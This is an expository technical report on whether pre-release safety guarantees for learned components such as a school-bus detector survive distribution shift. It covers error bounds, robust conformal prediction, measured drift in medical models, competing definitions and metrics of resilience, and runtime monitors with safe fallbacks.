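The same inequality holds for the average of any loss between 0 and 1.

The bound is correct but rarely useful for safety. Suppose the old error equalled the target of 0.1 percent, and 5 percent of clips now show LED buses while the rest are as before. The distance is 0.05, so the bound permits an error of 5.1 percent, 51 times the target. No proof could improve on this bound using the distance alone, because a detector that failed on every LED bus would have an error of about 5.1 percent.

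In other cases the bound is much too high. When the share of rare clips rises from 1 to 20 percent, the distance is 0.19 and the bound is 19.2 percent, while the actual error is 2.1 percent. The distance does not account for the detector getting nine out of ten rare clips right.

The bound is useful only if the distance is tiny. If the detector had an error of 0.05 percent in testing, the bound would keep it within the 0.1 percent target only for distances up to 0.0005. One clip of a new kind in every 2,000 would reach that limit. Engineers also have no direct way to measure the distance between collections of photographs, because two collections with no images in common are at a distance of 1 when compared image by image.

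Gokavarapu and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance instead, which takes account of how similar the inputs are. It is the average distance by which one would have to move the old inputs to turn them into the new ones. If that distance is at most $\rho$, and moving an input by one unit changes the loss by at most $L$, then

$$\text{new average loss} \le \text{old average loss} + \rho L$$

For a model with $L = 2$ and an average move of 0.01, the loss rises by at most 0.02.

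This bound requires a proven value for $L$ and an unchanged relation between inputs and correct outputs. For deep networks, the values that are simplest to prove are very large. If each of 20 layers can at most double the distance between two inputs, multiplying these factors gives an $L$ of about a million. The verification tools described earlier can find tighter values, but mostly for small networks or small regions of input.

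### A small shift that reverses the result

Gokavarapu and colleagues also show by example that, contrary to a common belief, error can rise sharply even when the inputs shift only slightly. In their example, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct label is always 0, and the model always outputs 0, so its error is zero. If the inputs then move by a tiny amount $\rho$ and the correct label becomes 1 everywhere, the error jumps from 0 to 100 percent, however small $\rho$ is.

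The shift in the inputs doesn't cause the failure, however. The model ignores its input, and all the damage comes from reversing the labels, which Gokavarapu and colleagues say they did on purpose. The counterexample therefore shows that comparing camera images alone can't rule out a ruined detector, not that a tiny change to the images can ruin one. The imagined law about amber lamps illustrates the same point, since it changes the correct labels but not the images.

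A sharp decision boundary can cause the same jump even if the labels don't change. Suppose the correct label is always 0, and the model outputs 0 for inputs up to 0.5 and 1 for larger inputs. If all the old inputs lie just below 0.5 and all the new ones just above it, the error again goes from 0 to 100 percent after a very small move. No finite $L$ exists for this model, so the Wasserstein bound offers no guarantee. The two examples show why the bound needs both of its conditions.

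### Assuming that the shift is bounded

Engineers could accept that conditions will change and assume only that the change will stay within a stated limit. The most developed version of this idea builds on conformal prediction, the method used to enlarge the boxes in the robot experiment. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain the basic form in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*.

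Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and engineers record the size of its error on 99 calibration frames. If the next frame comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. This argument works for any network and any distribution, but it requires the new frame to come from the same distribution as the calibration frames. On the first foggy morning, the new error may be much more likely to rank among the largest.

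*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this condition. (STL, or signal temporal logic, is a formal language for requirements that extend over time.) Let $\delta$ be the allowed probability of failure and $\epsilon$ an assumed upper limit on the total-variation distance. Engineers take the calibration error at about the level $1 - \delta + \epsilon$ of the ranking, instead of $1 - \delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\epsilon$ is 0.03, they use roughly the 98th percentile instead of the 95th.

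The larger the assumed shift, the more calibration examples they need. The minimum number is $(1-\delta+\epsilon)/(\delta-\epsilon)$, which for a 5 percent allowance gives:

| Assumed limit on the shift | Calibration examples needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19 |
| 0.03 | 49 |
| 0.04 | 99 |
| 0.049 | 999 |
| 0.05 | No number is enough |

Once the assumed shift equals the allowed failure probability, the only valid bound on the error is infinite. If the allowed failure probability is 0.1 percent, engineers must justify a limit on the shift below 0.001 to get a finite error bound.

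Robust conformal prediction works when the assumed limit is right. Zhao and colleagues tested it on the simulated altitude of an F-16, with random noise of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in the test data. Over 50 repetitions, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the target of valid predictions in 80 percent of cases, while the robust version reached it with an assumed limit of 0.142.

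The second experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how quickly total variation grows. A simulated robot arm picks up a box from a random place in a square of 20 by 20 centimetres, and the shift moves that square by one centimetre along each side. Even this small change makes the total variation distance between the two distributions of starting positions almost 0.1. They reduce the problem by applying the limit to the prediction errors instead of the full trajectories, since the distance between the error distributions cannot be larger and may be much smaller.

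To find the limit $\epsilon$, they compared 800 trajectories from the original conditions with 800 from the shifted ones. That is reasonable for testing a method, but engineers preparing a release have no recordings of conditions that will arise two years later. Robust conformal prediction suits changes that someone can sample in advance, such as the gap between a simulator and a prototype. For the LED buses, the engineers would have had to guess $\epsilon$, and the guarantee would have depended on how accurate that guess was.

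### Measured changes in performance

Medicine offers some of the clearest measurements, because hospitals record both the inputs and what happened to each patient afterwards. The size of the loss varies a great deal:

| Model | Score near the training data | Score on later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant hospital infections | AUC 0.924 (2020–2023) | AUC 0.586 (2024) |
| Admission from an emergency department | AUC 0.860 (2016–2017) | AUC 0.875 (mean, 2018–2023) |

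*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* predicted which infections would resist every antibiotic. Its model scored 0.924 in cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train on four fifths of the data and test on the remaining fifth. On the 2024 patients, of whom there were only 60, the same model did little better than guessing. The 95 percent confidence interval, from 0.468 to 0.695, includes the guessing score of 0.5, and even the top of the interval is far below 0.924.

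The share of infections that were fully resistant fell from 75.7 to 37.6 percent over the same period, but this change alone cannot explain the drop in AUC. The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients from one group against patients from the other, so it stays the same when one group only becomes smaller. Either the patients within each group had changed, or cross-validation had overstated the model's performance.

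*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that estimated at triage whether an emergency patient would need a bed. Researchers ran it on six years of later records without retraining it. The AUC rose slightly, but the average daily bed error, the difference between forecast and actual demand for beds, rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022.

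Both results can be true because a model can still rank patients correctly when all its probabilities are too high. If 150 patients arrive in a day and each estimate is five percentage points too high, the forecast is 7.5 beds too high, but the ranking is unchanged. A hospital that tracked only the AUC, which measures only ranking, would have missed this error. The figure of 0.04 is biased in the model's favor because it comes from the data used to fit the model.

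Some models perform almost as well on new patients even when their training data is years old. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong trained a mortality model separately on each year of data from 2008 to 2017 and tested every version on patients from 2018. The version trained on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.852, only 0.026 lower than the version trained on 2017 data (0.878). The best version, trained on 2013 data, had an AUC of 0.881, so newer data did not always help.

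*High Time for Pathology AI* describes loss of performance over time as a risk, not an inevitability. It cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91 percent of 128 model-dataset combinations, and cautions against reading this as the share of medical tools that will degrade. The study shows that degradation is common enough to plan for, but it doesn't give engineers a rate to apply to a new component.

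Driving perception has less evidence of this kind. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) describes the robustness of modern detectors under changing conditions as still insufficiently characterised. Its design is a good way to fill this gap because it leaves all bad weather out of the training data and then compares detectors in bad weather, so any loss in performance reflects the change in conditions. Such tests can only cover changes that researchers already know about, such as fog or rain, so they cannot measure the effect of vehicles that have not been built yet.

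### Why the guarantee cannot be assumed to last

The argument against relying on a single verification before release runs as follows:

1. A guarantee for a frozen model is conditional on a set or distribution of inputs and on a specification.
2. In use, the inputs or the correct outputs can change so that the condition no longer holds.
3. Engineers cannot fully check before release whether the condition will continue to hold.
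4. They therefore cannot assume that the guarantee will last.

The conclusion is about what engineers can justifiably assume, not whether the model will fail. The Hong Kong mortality model, for example, held up for a decade, but the researchers found this out only because they had the 2018 patients to test it on.

The National Academies committee's Finding 3-7 supports the third premise. The committee found that the validity of learned components depends on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, particularly for components that detect novel inputs or departures from the operating domain. The central assumption is that the training data vary in every important way that future data will.

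The committee's reason is that a network learns to represent only those aspects of an image that help with its training task. If every bus in the training data has round lamps, the network has no need to represent lamp shape. When a later bus has a flat LED bar instead, the network's internal representation may leave out that difference. The engineers could test for this if they thought of lamp shape, but they have no complete list of such properties.

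The argument is weaker for a small controller whose proof covers every state it might encounter. Its guarantee depends mainly on the requirements and the model of the machine it controls, and engineers can inspect both.

### Narrowing the operating domain

The obvious way to make the second premise false is to keep conditions from changing. Engineers could restrict the car to a few streets, in daylight and good weather, and program it not to drive outside those limits. This removes many problems. For example, engineers don't need evidence about how the car performs in snow if it never drives in snow.

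Two problems remain. First, the car has to recognise when it has left its domain, and if a learned component judges the weather, that component makes mistakes too. Second, a restriction excludes only the conditions someone thought to name. The LED bus, for example, stops on an approved street in approved weather. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) similarly notes that a hospital model's performance can fall over time even when it stays in the one setting its developers designed it for.

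The engineers could add "no LED buses" to the restrictions only after learning that LED buses existed. In an open world, they would have to keep adding restrictions for as long as new things appeared. How much protection a narrow domain provides depends on how often new things appear, which is an empirical question.

Dietterich thinks engineers can fit learned components into ordinary safety engineering for known hazards, but he states that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty, which limits this approach. A proof of safety in an open world would require that guarantee, because the system would always have to detect when an input lay beyond its competence. Engineers can still prove safety relative to stated assumptions and make progress by weakening them, but in an open world some assumption about future inputs always remains.

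### Training on more of the world

Foundation models, large networks trained on very broad collections of data, may only partly answer the third premise. Training data that cover millions of vehicles from many countries probably include LED lamp bars, and an object missing from the data may still resemble something in them. Dietterich credits such models with major improvements in detecting anomalies. The National Academies committee says the current approach is to train on as much diverse data as possible, but adds that nothing guarantees the data will include every kind of variation that matters.

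The robot experiment is a small example of the gap. Dixit and colleagues used a pre-trained detector, 3DETR, and in simulation they placed a chair directly between the robot and its goal. Across 100 test rooms, the detector without their calibration missed the 85 percent safety target. 3DETR dates from 2021, and a newer model might well pass. Engineers would still have to test it, and their test would again sample the conditions they could record at the time.

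Broad training should make failures from changed inputs rarer, and it may be the most practical improvement. It helps much less when the correct output for a given input changes. For example, a model trained on every school bus would still give the old answer after a new law changed the correct one.

### Ordinary software in a changing world

Verified software can fail when conditions change even if it uses no machine learning. A rule that calculates braking distance from the friction of dry asphalt will be wrong on ice, even if its code provably matches the specification. Abrecht and colleagues at the automotive supplier Bosch also say that risks from unknown influences affect every automated-driving system, with or without a neural network.

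The objection is correct about the logic, since all three premises apply to any fixed program in an open world. But engineers can trace the effects of a change more easily in the braking rule than in a neural network. The rule contains a number for friction, and anyone who reads the code can see that ice will make that number wrong and work out by how much. A neural network has no line of code for lamp shape. Abrecht and colleagues note that people mostly cannot interpret the features a network learns, which reduces much of its evaluation to statistical tests of a black box. Networks can also respond strongly to small changes that people would consider irrelevant, so engineers cannot rely on their own sense of which changes matter.

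The automotive industry already treats pre-release evidence about a whole vehicle as incomplete. The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the system is broken. It requires manufacturers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep monitoring their vehicles in operation to check their estimate of that risk and find new risks as the surroundings change.

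## What resilience means for a learned component

Manufacturers that monitor their vehicles after release sometimes find that a component performs worse than it did in testing. The resulting harm depends on how resilient the whole system is. But the word "resilience" came to engineering from several fields, and researchers still disagree about what it covers and how to measure it.

### Where the word comes from

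In computing, the term "resilience" grew out of research on dependability. Laprie (2007), in *Resilience*, defined a dependable system as one that delivers a service its users can justifiably trust. He also distinguished a fault, the cause of trouble, from an error in the system's internal state and a failure of its service. For the school-bus detector, the lack of LED lamp bars in the training data is a fault that lies dormant until the first LED bus arrives. The wrong label is an error, and a failure occurs if the car then drives past the bus. Laprie also counts following a wrong specification as a failure, which covers the engineers' mistake about amber lamps.

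Engineers had called computers "resilient" for more than 30 years, mostly as a synonym for fault-tolerant, before Laprie defined resilience as dependability that persists when the system faces change. He sorted changes by their nature, their time scale and how foreseeable they were. A foggy morning is a short environmental change that everybody expects. The arrival of LED buses is also an environmental change, but it lasts for years and the engineers did not foresee it.

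Laprie's definition permits failures as long as they are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable. In a later lecture, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie concluded that systems facing continuous change need verification in operation as well as before deployment.

*How Resilient is your computer system?* proposes a stricter test, under which a system is resilient if its protective mechanisms remain valid after changes. Suppose the engineers tuned a monitor to flag unusual images from the car's old camera. A new camera with slightly different colours might make the monitor flag every image, or none. The car would then lose the monitor's protection even if the detector still worked well.

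Resilience engineering began separately, among safety experts who studied industrial plants, railways and hospitals. Strigini (2012) recounts in *Fault tolerance and resilience* that they thought safety work put too much effort into listing the causes of accidents and planning a defence against each, and too little into people's ability to respond to events nobody had planned for. In *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, Erik Hollnagel, one of the field's founders, gave a working definition of a resilient system as one that can adjust how it functions before, during or after a disturbance, so that it continues to perform as required. Woods (2018) adds in *Resilience is a Verb* that resilience is what a system can do when conditions change, and objects to treating it as a state that a system reaches and keeps.

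The rival meanings became numerous enough that Woods (2015) sorted them into four concepts:

- Rebound is a return to the earlier level of performance after a shock.
- Robustness is the capacity to absorb disturbances.
- Graceful extensibility is the capacity to stretch when a surprise pushes the system past its limits.
- Sustained adaptability is the capacity to go on adapting over the long term.

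Woods himself works mainly with graceful extensibility. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), he contrasts it with brittleness, a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system beyond its limits. He proposes measuring how close a system is to saturation, the point at which it has used up its capacity to respond. Suppose the school-bus cars share ten remote operators, who watch a car's video and advise it. On a normal morning, two operators are busy. In heavy fog, nine are busy, and the cars still handle every bus correctly. The performance record shows no errors, but if two more cars call at once, one gets no answer.

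A frozen network can be robust by itself but cannot adapt. The other three capacities have to come from outside it, from sources such as monitors, other sensors, operators and the engineers who retrain it. For most learned components, resilience is therefore a property of the system that contains them.

Strigini suggests that the word causes confusion because each technical community tends to use "resilience" for whatever is more flexible than its own usual practice. He cites an infrastructure paper in which burying power cables to protect them from hurricanes may not count as resilience, but installing spare cables does. Buried cables would qualify under Woods's second concept.

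### Heavy fog on the school run

A single disturbance is enough to distinguish resilience from related concepts. Suppose heavy fog settles on the invented city at seven in the morning and reduces the distance at which the detector can recognise flashing lamps from 100 metres to 30.

*Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (Wang, Zhang and Li, 2026) defines reliability as the probability that a system keeps performing its function for a given period. Fog affects reliability only through its frequency. If the city has heavy fog on two of its 180 school days, a detector that fails on those days and no others will work on 98.9 percent of school days. That figure doesn't measure how bad the failures are on the two foggy mornings.

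Wang and colleagues define robustness as withstanding a disturbance without any change in behaviour or configuration. At 45 miles an hour, the car travels 40 metres while the detector collects its two seconds of video and about 40 more while it brakes firmly, so the detector has to recognise the lamps from 80 metres away. This detector is not robust by that definition, because it does not recognise them from that distance in the fog with the same weights and settings.

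In its work on automated driving, the University of York defines the terms differently. It calls a system robust if it copes with known causes of failure and resilient if it copes with unknown ones. By that definition, the LED buses would test a car's resilience but fog could not, because engineers already know about fog.

Fault tolerance means delivering correct service despite faults, usually by using spare parts. A second identical camera protects the car if the first breaks, but fog obscures the view of both. Wang and colleagues recommend diversity for such cases, meaning backups that work in different ways. Radar can detect a large vehicle through fog but cannot show whether its lamps are flashing, so the car would have to stop for every stationary bus.

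Graceful degradation is a planned reduction in service as conditions get worse. The car slows to 15 miles an hour, so the passengers arrive late. At that speed, it needs only about 18 metres to collect the video and stop, which is well within the detector's reduced range of 30 metres.

Resilience includes detecting a loss of performance, responding to it, recovering, and adapting afterwards. When fog shortens the range of a car's object detector, the car has to detect the change, slow down before it reaches an obstacle such as a bus, and return to normal speed once the fog has lifted and the lens is dry. Engineers then use recordings from the drive to improve the detector, so that it loses less range in the next fog. If the car slows down in every fog but the detector never improves, the system degrades gracefully without adapting.

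### The resilience curve

Engineers often describe resilience with a graph of performance over time. Let $P(t)$ be the share of stopped school buses that the cars handle correctly, and let $P_R(t)$ be the share they would have handled correctly without the disturbance. In the typical curve, performance drops, may stay low for a while, and then recovers. The depth of the drop and the time to recovery can be read straight from the graph, as can the final level. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, calculate the total loss as the area between the two lines, from the start of the disturbance $t_f$ to full recovery $t_h$:

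$$RL = \int_{t_f}^{t_h} \big[P_R(t) - P(t)\big]\,dt$$

Suppose one fleet's performance drops by 0.4 in the fog and recovers in a straight line over 10 hours. Another fleet's performance drops by 0.1, stays there for 20 hours and then recovers at once. Their losses are

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.4 \times 10 = 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times 20 = 2$$

performance-hours. If school buses stopped at a constant rate all day and night, the two fleets would mishandle equally many.

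School buses keep school hours, though. Say each fleet meets 50 stopped buses between seven and nine in the morning and another 50 between two and four in the afternoon, with the fog arriving at seven:

| Fleet | Mishandled in the morning | Mishandled in the afternoon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop of 0.4, recovering over 10 hours | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Drop of 0.1, lasting 20 hours | 5 | 5 | 10 |

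The same area of loss comes with more than twice as many mishandled buses, because the deep drop coincides with the morning run.

How far performance falls can also matter in itself. Wang and colleagues distinguish the performance that engineers intend from the minimum they can accept. If the minimum is 0.8, the first fleet spends five hours below it and the second never drops below it.

Strzoda and colleagues also divide the area under the actual curve by the area under the reference curve, which gives a score between 0 and 1. Measured from the drop to full recovery, the first fleet scores 8/10, or 0.8, and the second scores 18/20, or 0.9. Over the same 20 hours, both score 0.9. An analyst can therefore make the second fleet look better, or make the two look equal, by choosing the period.

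The final performance level should be reported separately because a permanent loss has no recovery time. If performance settled 0.05 below its old level, the cars would lose another 2 performance-hours every 40 hours until somebody fixed the problem.

### How recent measures disagree

The boundaries between the stages of a resilience curve are hard to place. Strzoda and colleagues trained classifiers to find them in simulated wireless networks where one to three of the four base stations or access points failed for 20 or 40 seconds. The classifiers identified normal operation and the initial loss almost perfectly. For the recovery stage, the best classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 74 percent. Most of the mistakes were confusions between recovery and the loss before it.

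Even so, the best estimates of the total loss and the overall score were within 1 percent on average for the wireless networks. Both results can hold because the area depends on when the disturbance starts and when recovery is complete. Misplacing a boundary between those points changes the measured duration and average depth of the low stage, but not the area. The best models' average errors ranged from 1.65 to 9.56 percent on data from a simulated airport, which the classifiers had not trained on.

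In *Resilience Quantification and Its Support for Operational Resilience*, Matei and Zhenirovskyy (2026) propose scoring each kind of degradation from 0 to 1 and measuring a system's resilience as the volume of the set of combinations under which it still meets every requirement. If a car can tolerate any mixture of fog and lens dirt whose scores add up to no more than 1, that set fills half of the unit square, so the car's resilience is 0.5. The measure does not include recovery time.

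They applied this to a production line of about 110 machines that had to meet the weekly demand for parts. The measure helps a manager judge how much more wear the machines can take. But it treats common and rare degradations alike, and its value depends on how many kinds of degradation the engineers list. If they add sensor ageing to the car's list under the same rule, the volume falls from 1/2 to 1/6, although the car is no worse. By Wang and colleagues' definitions, much of what the measure captures is robustness.

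*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) turns three of Woods's four concepts into measurements. It compares ten methods of controlling simulated household robots on 400 tasks. Recovery cost is the extra work a robot needs to get back on course, relative to the work remaining. Instability is how much its behaviour changes after a small change in its instructions or surroundings. Stress capacity is the highest level of stress, from 0 to 1, at which its performance stays acceptable. Five of the ten methods are enough to show the pattern:

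| Method | Tasks completed successfully | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Stress capacity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 57.0% | 38.5 | 0.283 | 0.78 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |

A different one of the ten methods scores best on each of the four measures. Reflexion and CoPAL succeed about equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost is 4.8 times as high, a difference that doesn't show up in a success rate. ReAct has the lowest recovery cost but fails at most of its tasks, so a buyer can't rely on recovery cost alone either.

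Improving one measure can also worsen another. A change meant to help robots under stress raised their completion score from 0.833 to 0.917 but increased recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6. All these results come from simulation, and a language model supplied some of the signals used for scoring, so the ranking may not hold for real robots.

None of these studies measures long-term adaptation. The household-robot study leaves sustained adaptability for later work because a single task shows little of it. Strzoda and colleagues merge the adaptation stage with normal operation because their simulated networks only returned to their previous level of performance. A performance curve from one event cannot show whether a system learned from the event or merely survived it, so engineers also need to see how the system performs in a second event.

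Rimawi (2025), in *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied repeated disruptions to an industrial robot that learns to classify objects from human demonstrations while it works. He disrupted the robot by darkening its images. Adding decision-making software helped it recover faster but increased carbon emissions. Repeated disruptions also caused catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, so performance could drop again when the disruption ended.

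Rimawi measures performance by how much the robot does without human help. This is sensible on a production line. But asking a remote operator for help may be the best available response for a car in fog, and the same measure would count it as a loss of performance.

### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose a car's detector can't find the road in fog, so the car stops in its lane. Nobody is hurt, but an ambulance behind it can't get past. The performance curve stays level if it measures collision avoidance, but falls to zero on that street if it measures traffic flow. Woods calls this working at cross-purposes, where a response suits one part of a system but harms the whole. Two hundred cars with the same detector might all stop in the same fog. Engineers therefore have to measure the effect on the road as well as on the car. A car that pulled over would do well on both measures.

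Rapid recovery can make frequent failures easy to miss. By Laprie's figures, a computer that fails every 100 hours and restarts in a minute is available 99.98 percent of the time. Over a year of continuous use, it fails about 88 times. If each failure is a complete outage, the total loss is about 1.5 performance-hours, less than either fleet lost on its one foggy day. This would be a good record for a website, but for the school-bus detector it would mean about 88 separate minutes a year in which the car might pass a bus without detecting it. Wang and colleagues state that resilience does not imply reliability. An assessment therefore has to report the number of failures as well as the curve for each one.

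Recovery doesn't help a person killed by the first failure. Suppose the detector misses one bus, the car hits a child, and the detector labels the next bus correctly. The graph shows a dip lasting a few seconds. When harm is irreversible, the useful measure is the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm. In fog there is some time, because the detector's range shrinks before a bus appears. With the LED bus, the first sign of trouble may be the bus itself. Protection then has to come from something already in place that works the first time, such as a rule to slow to walking pace beside any large stopped vehicle.

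A system can also appear to recover because someone has lowered its goal. Suppose the cars handle only 90 percent of buses correctly after a change, and the company makes 90 percent its new reference level. The loss in the formula becomes zero, even though the cars' behavior hasn't improved. The volume measure has the same weakness, since removing a requirement can never shrink the set of tolerable degradations.

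Some changes of goal are legitimate. Woods counts new priorities as one way a system extends its performance, citing emergency rooms that reorganise after a mass-casualty event. Matei and Zhenirovskyy likewise list adjusting the requirements as one way to keep a worn production line useful. Whether a change is legitimate depends on who makes it and whether they disclose it. If engineers fix the reference level before the disturbance and report any later change to it, others can distinguish a system that adapted from one that was only relabelled as resilient.

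### An excuse for weak verification?

The International Risk Governance Center (IRGC, 2018) warns that resilience may not discourage people from taking inappropriate risks. With a learned component, a manufacturer under pressure to release might test the detector less, reasoning that monitors will catch its mistakes and updates will correct them. People on the road would then discover the failures that test engineers should have found. Claims of resilience are also hard to disprove before release, because the surprises that would test them have not happened yet.

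Strigini further supports the objection by noting that flexible defences are complex and may themselves behave in unforeseen and harmful ways. For example, a monitor that mistakes low sun for a broken camera could make the car brake hard in front of a lorry. He also points out that some organisations achieve safety through rigid, pre-planned procedures, without resilience in this sense.

Recovery depends on parts that also need verification. Suppose the detector misses one flashing bus in 100 and a monitor catches 90 percent of those misses, so that together they miss one bus in 1,000. By the $3/n$ rule, the engineers need about 30 independent detector misses, all caught by the monitor, to show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor fails to catch no more than 10 percent. The detector produces that many misses in about 3,000 encounters with flashing buses. Showing directly that the detector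 and monitor together miss no more than one bus in 1,000 also takes about 3,000 encounters, so the monitor does not reduce the amount of road testing.

Engineers can cause misses deliberately by covering lamps or altering recordings, although the monitor may catch these more easily than real ones. They can also keep the recovery behaviour simple enough to prove correct, as verification tools can already do for small controllers.

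The research on resilience does not recommend less work before release. Laprie wanted checks in operation to complement earlier verification. Campean, Kabir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems*, propose a rigorous analysis at the design stage, which engineers then update with data from operation.

The objection holds against any manufacturer that offers resilience as a reason to test less, but it doesn't show that a well-tested detector should go without a monitor and a safe way to slow down. Engineers must also verify these additions, and the monitor is the hardest part to verify because it has to work in conditions for which nobody has test data.

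## Detecting changed conditions and falling back to a safe state

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks, while a system operates, whether to trust a learned component's input or output. If the check fails, the system switches to a fallback, a simpler behaviour for which engineers have a stronger safety argument. For the school-bus car, the monitor might compare each clip with the training data, and the fallback might be to slow to walking pace beside any large stopped vehicle.

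### Checks on a single input

The simplest monitors check whether the system is within its operating domain. Dario and colleagues built one for their runway detector. It takes the aircraft's position and attitude, which other sensors could supply, and checks six numbers against stated ranges, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees. Because the monitor is a short list of rules, engineers can verify it like ordinary software. But it covers only conditions that someone has specified and a sensor measures. The runway detector's domain excludes fog, but the monitor could not check for it because the dataset had no weather data.

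A novelty detector measures how far an input lies from the training data. It usually works on features, the numbers $\phi(x)$ that a network computes from the input $x$ on the way to its answer. Engineers record the average $\mu$ of the features over the training data and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how they vary. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu)}$$

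If the features vary independently, this amounts to dividing each feature's difference from the average by its standard deviation before combining them. Suppose brightness has a standard deviation of 10 units and lamp spacing has a standard deviation of 1 unit. A clip that is 10 units brighter than average is at distance 1, while a clip whose lamp spacing is 10 units from average is at distance 10. Engineers then choose a threshold, perhaps one that 99 percent of ordinary clips fall below.

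The measure can only use differences that the features contain, so it may miss an LED bus if the network never learned to represent lamp shape.

Other novelty detectors, such as autoencoders, work independently of the monitored network. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unusual. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) warns that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features. The autoencoder might therefore reconstruct an LED bus well even though the monitored network cannot read its lamps.

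Another approach is to estimate the network's uncertainty. An ensemble does this by running several networks on the same clip and treating disagreement as a warning. This takes several times the computation, and Ferreira and colleagues conclude that approximate methods are still either too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety. A network's own confidence score requires no extra computation, but it is often high even when the network is wrong. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring 3D object detectors, adds that a detector that misses an object entirely may produce no candidate detection to score.

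The European aviation regulator's guidance separates monitoring of the input, the output and the "situation representation", which is what the network has extracted from the scene. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the third kind of monitor is still lacking. An image can look valid and produce a confident estimate of the aircraft's position even when the network has not activated the runway features it normally relies on. The paper proposes discarding the estimate in that case.

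### Checks over time and between sensors

A consistency monitor finds errors without needing the correct output for comparison. It checks for things that can't happen, such as a real object vanishing between one frame and the next. In a simulated test in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a mailbox hid up to 40 percent of a pedestrian on the pavement, and the pedestrian briefly disappeared from the detector's output. The monitor raised an alarm because it had been tracking a nearby person who could not have left the area.

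Engineers can also compare the network's output with data from a different sensor. Laser ranging (lidar) can show a solid object where a camera-based network detects only empty road. Ferreira and colleagues consider such comparisons very powerful, but mainly for geometric questions such as where an object is. No simple sensor can check a judgement about meaning, such as whether a bus is signalling drivers to stop.

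A gradual change may not make any single clip look unusual, so engineers also run statistical tests across many inputs. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats the problem as change-point detection, in which shortening the delay before an alarm also shortens the time between false alarms.

Suppose 1 percent of clips normally exceed the novelty threshold, and 10 percent do after new buses arrive. The test keeps a running total that never falls below zero. Each clip over the threshold adds $\ln(0.10/0.01) \approx 2.3$ to it, and every other clip subtracts $\ln(0.99/0.90) \approx 0.095$. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level $h$. For independent clips, false alarms are on average at least $e^h$ clips apart, and the alarm comes roughly $h/0.145$ clips after a real change:

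| Alarm level $h$ | Average gap between false alarms | Delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | At least 1,000 clips | About 48 clips |
| 13.8 | At least 1,000,000 clips | About 96 clips |

Doubling the delay makes false alarms a thousand times rarer, and the wait can still be short, since a large fleet could collect 96 clips in a morning. The test helps the engineers, but it can't help the first car to meet an LED bus, because that car has to act on one clip.

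### How well monitors perform in tests

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors in series on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. One checked the operating domain and another compared brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges with the training images. The last looked at values inside the network and rejected detections whose values fell outside the ranges recorded for correct ones. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, located it too loosely or reported a false one. These percentages follow from their results:

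| Monitor | Errors caught | Images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 22.8% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 20.3% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 19.8% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48.0% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together rejected 41 percent of the images and caught nearly half of all errors, while rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 41 percent. The detector's error rate was therefore only slightly lower on the images that passed all three monitors than on the full set. This comparison penalizes the domain monitor for doing its job, which is to reject images from outside the domain even when the detector handles them correctly. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with such monitors are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

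They also added artificial fog. In the heaviest fog, the image-statistics monitor caught 96 percent of the detector's errors but also rejected 94 percent of the images that the detector got right, so it was in effect detecting fog. In the lightest fog, it caught 37 percent of the errors and rejected 41 percent of the correct images, so a rejection was no useful indication of whether the detector was wrong.

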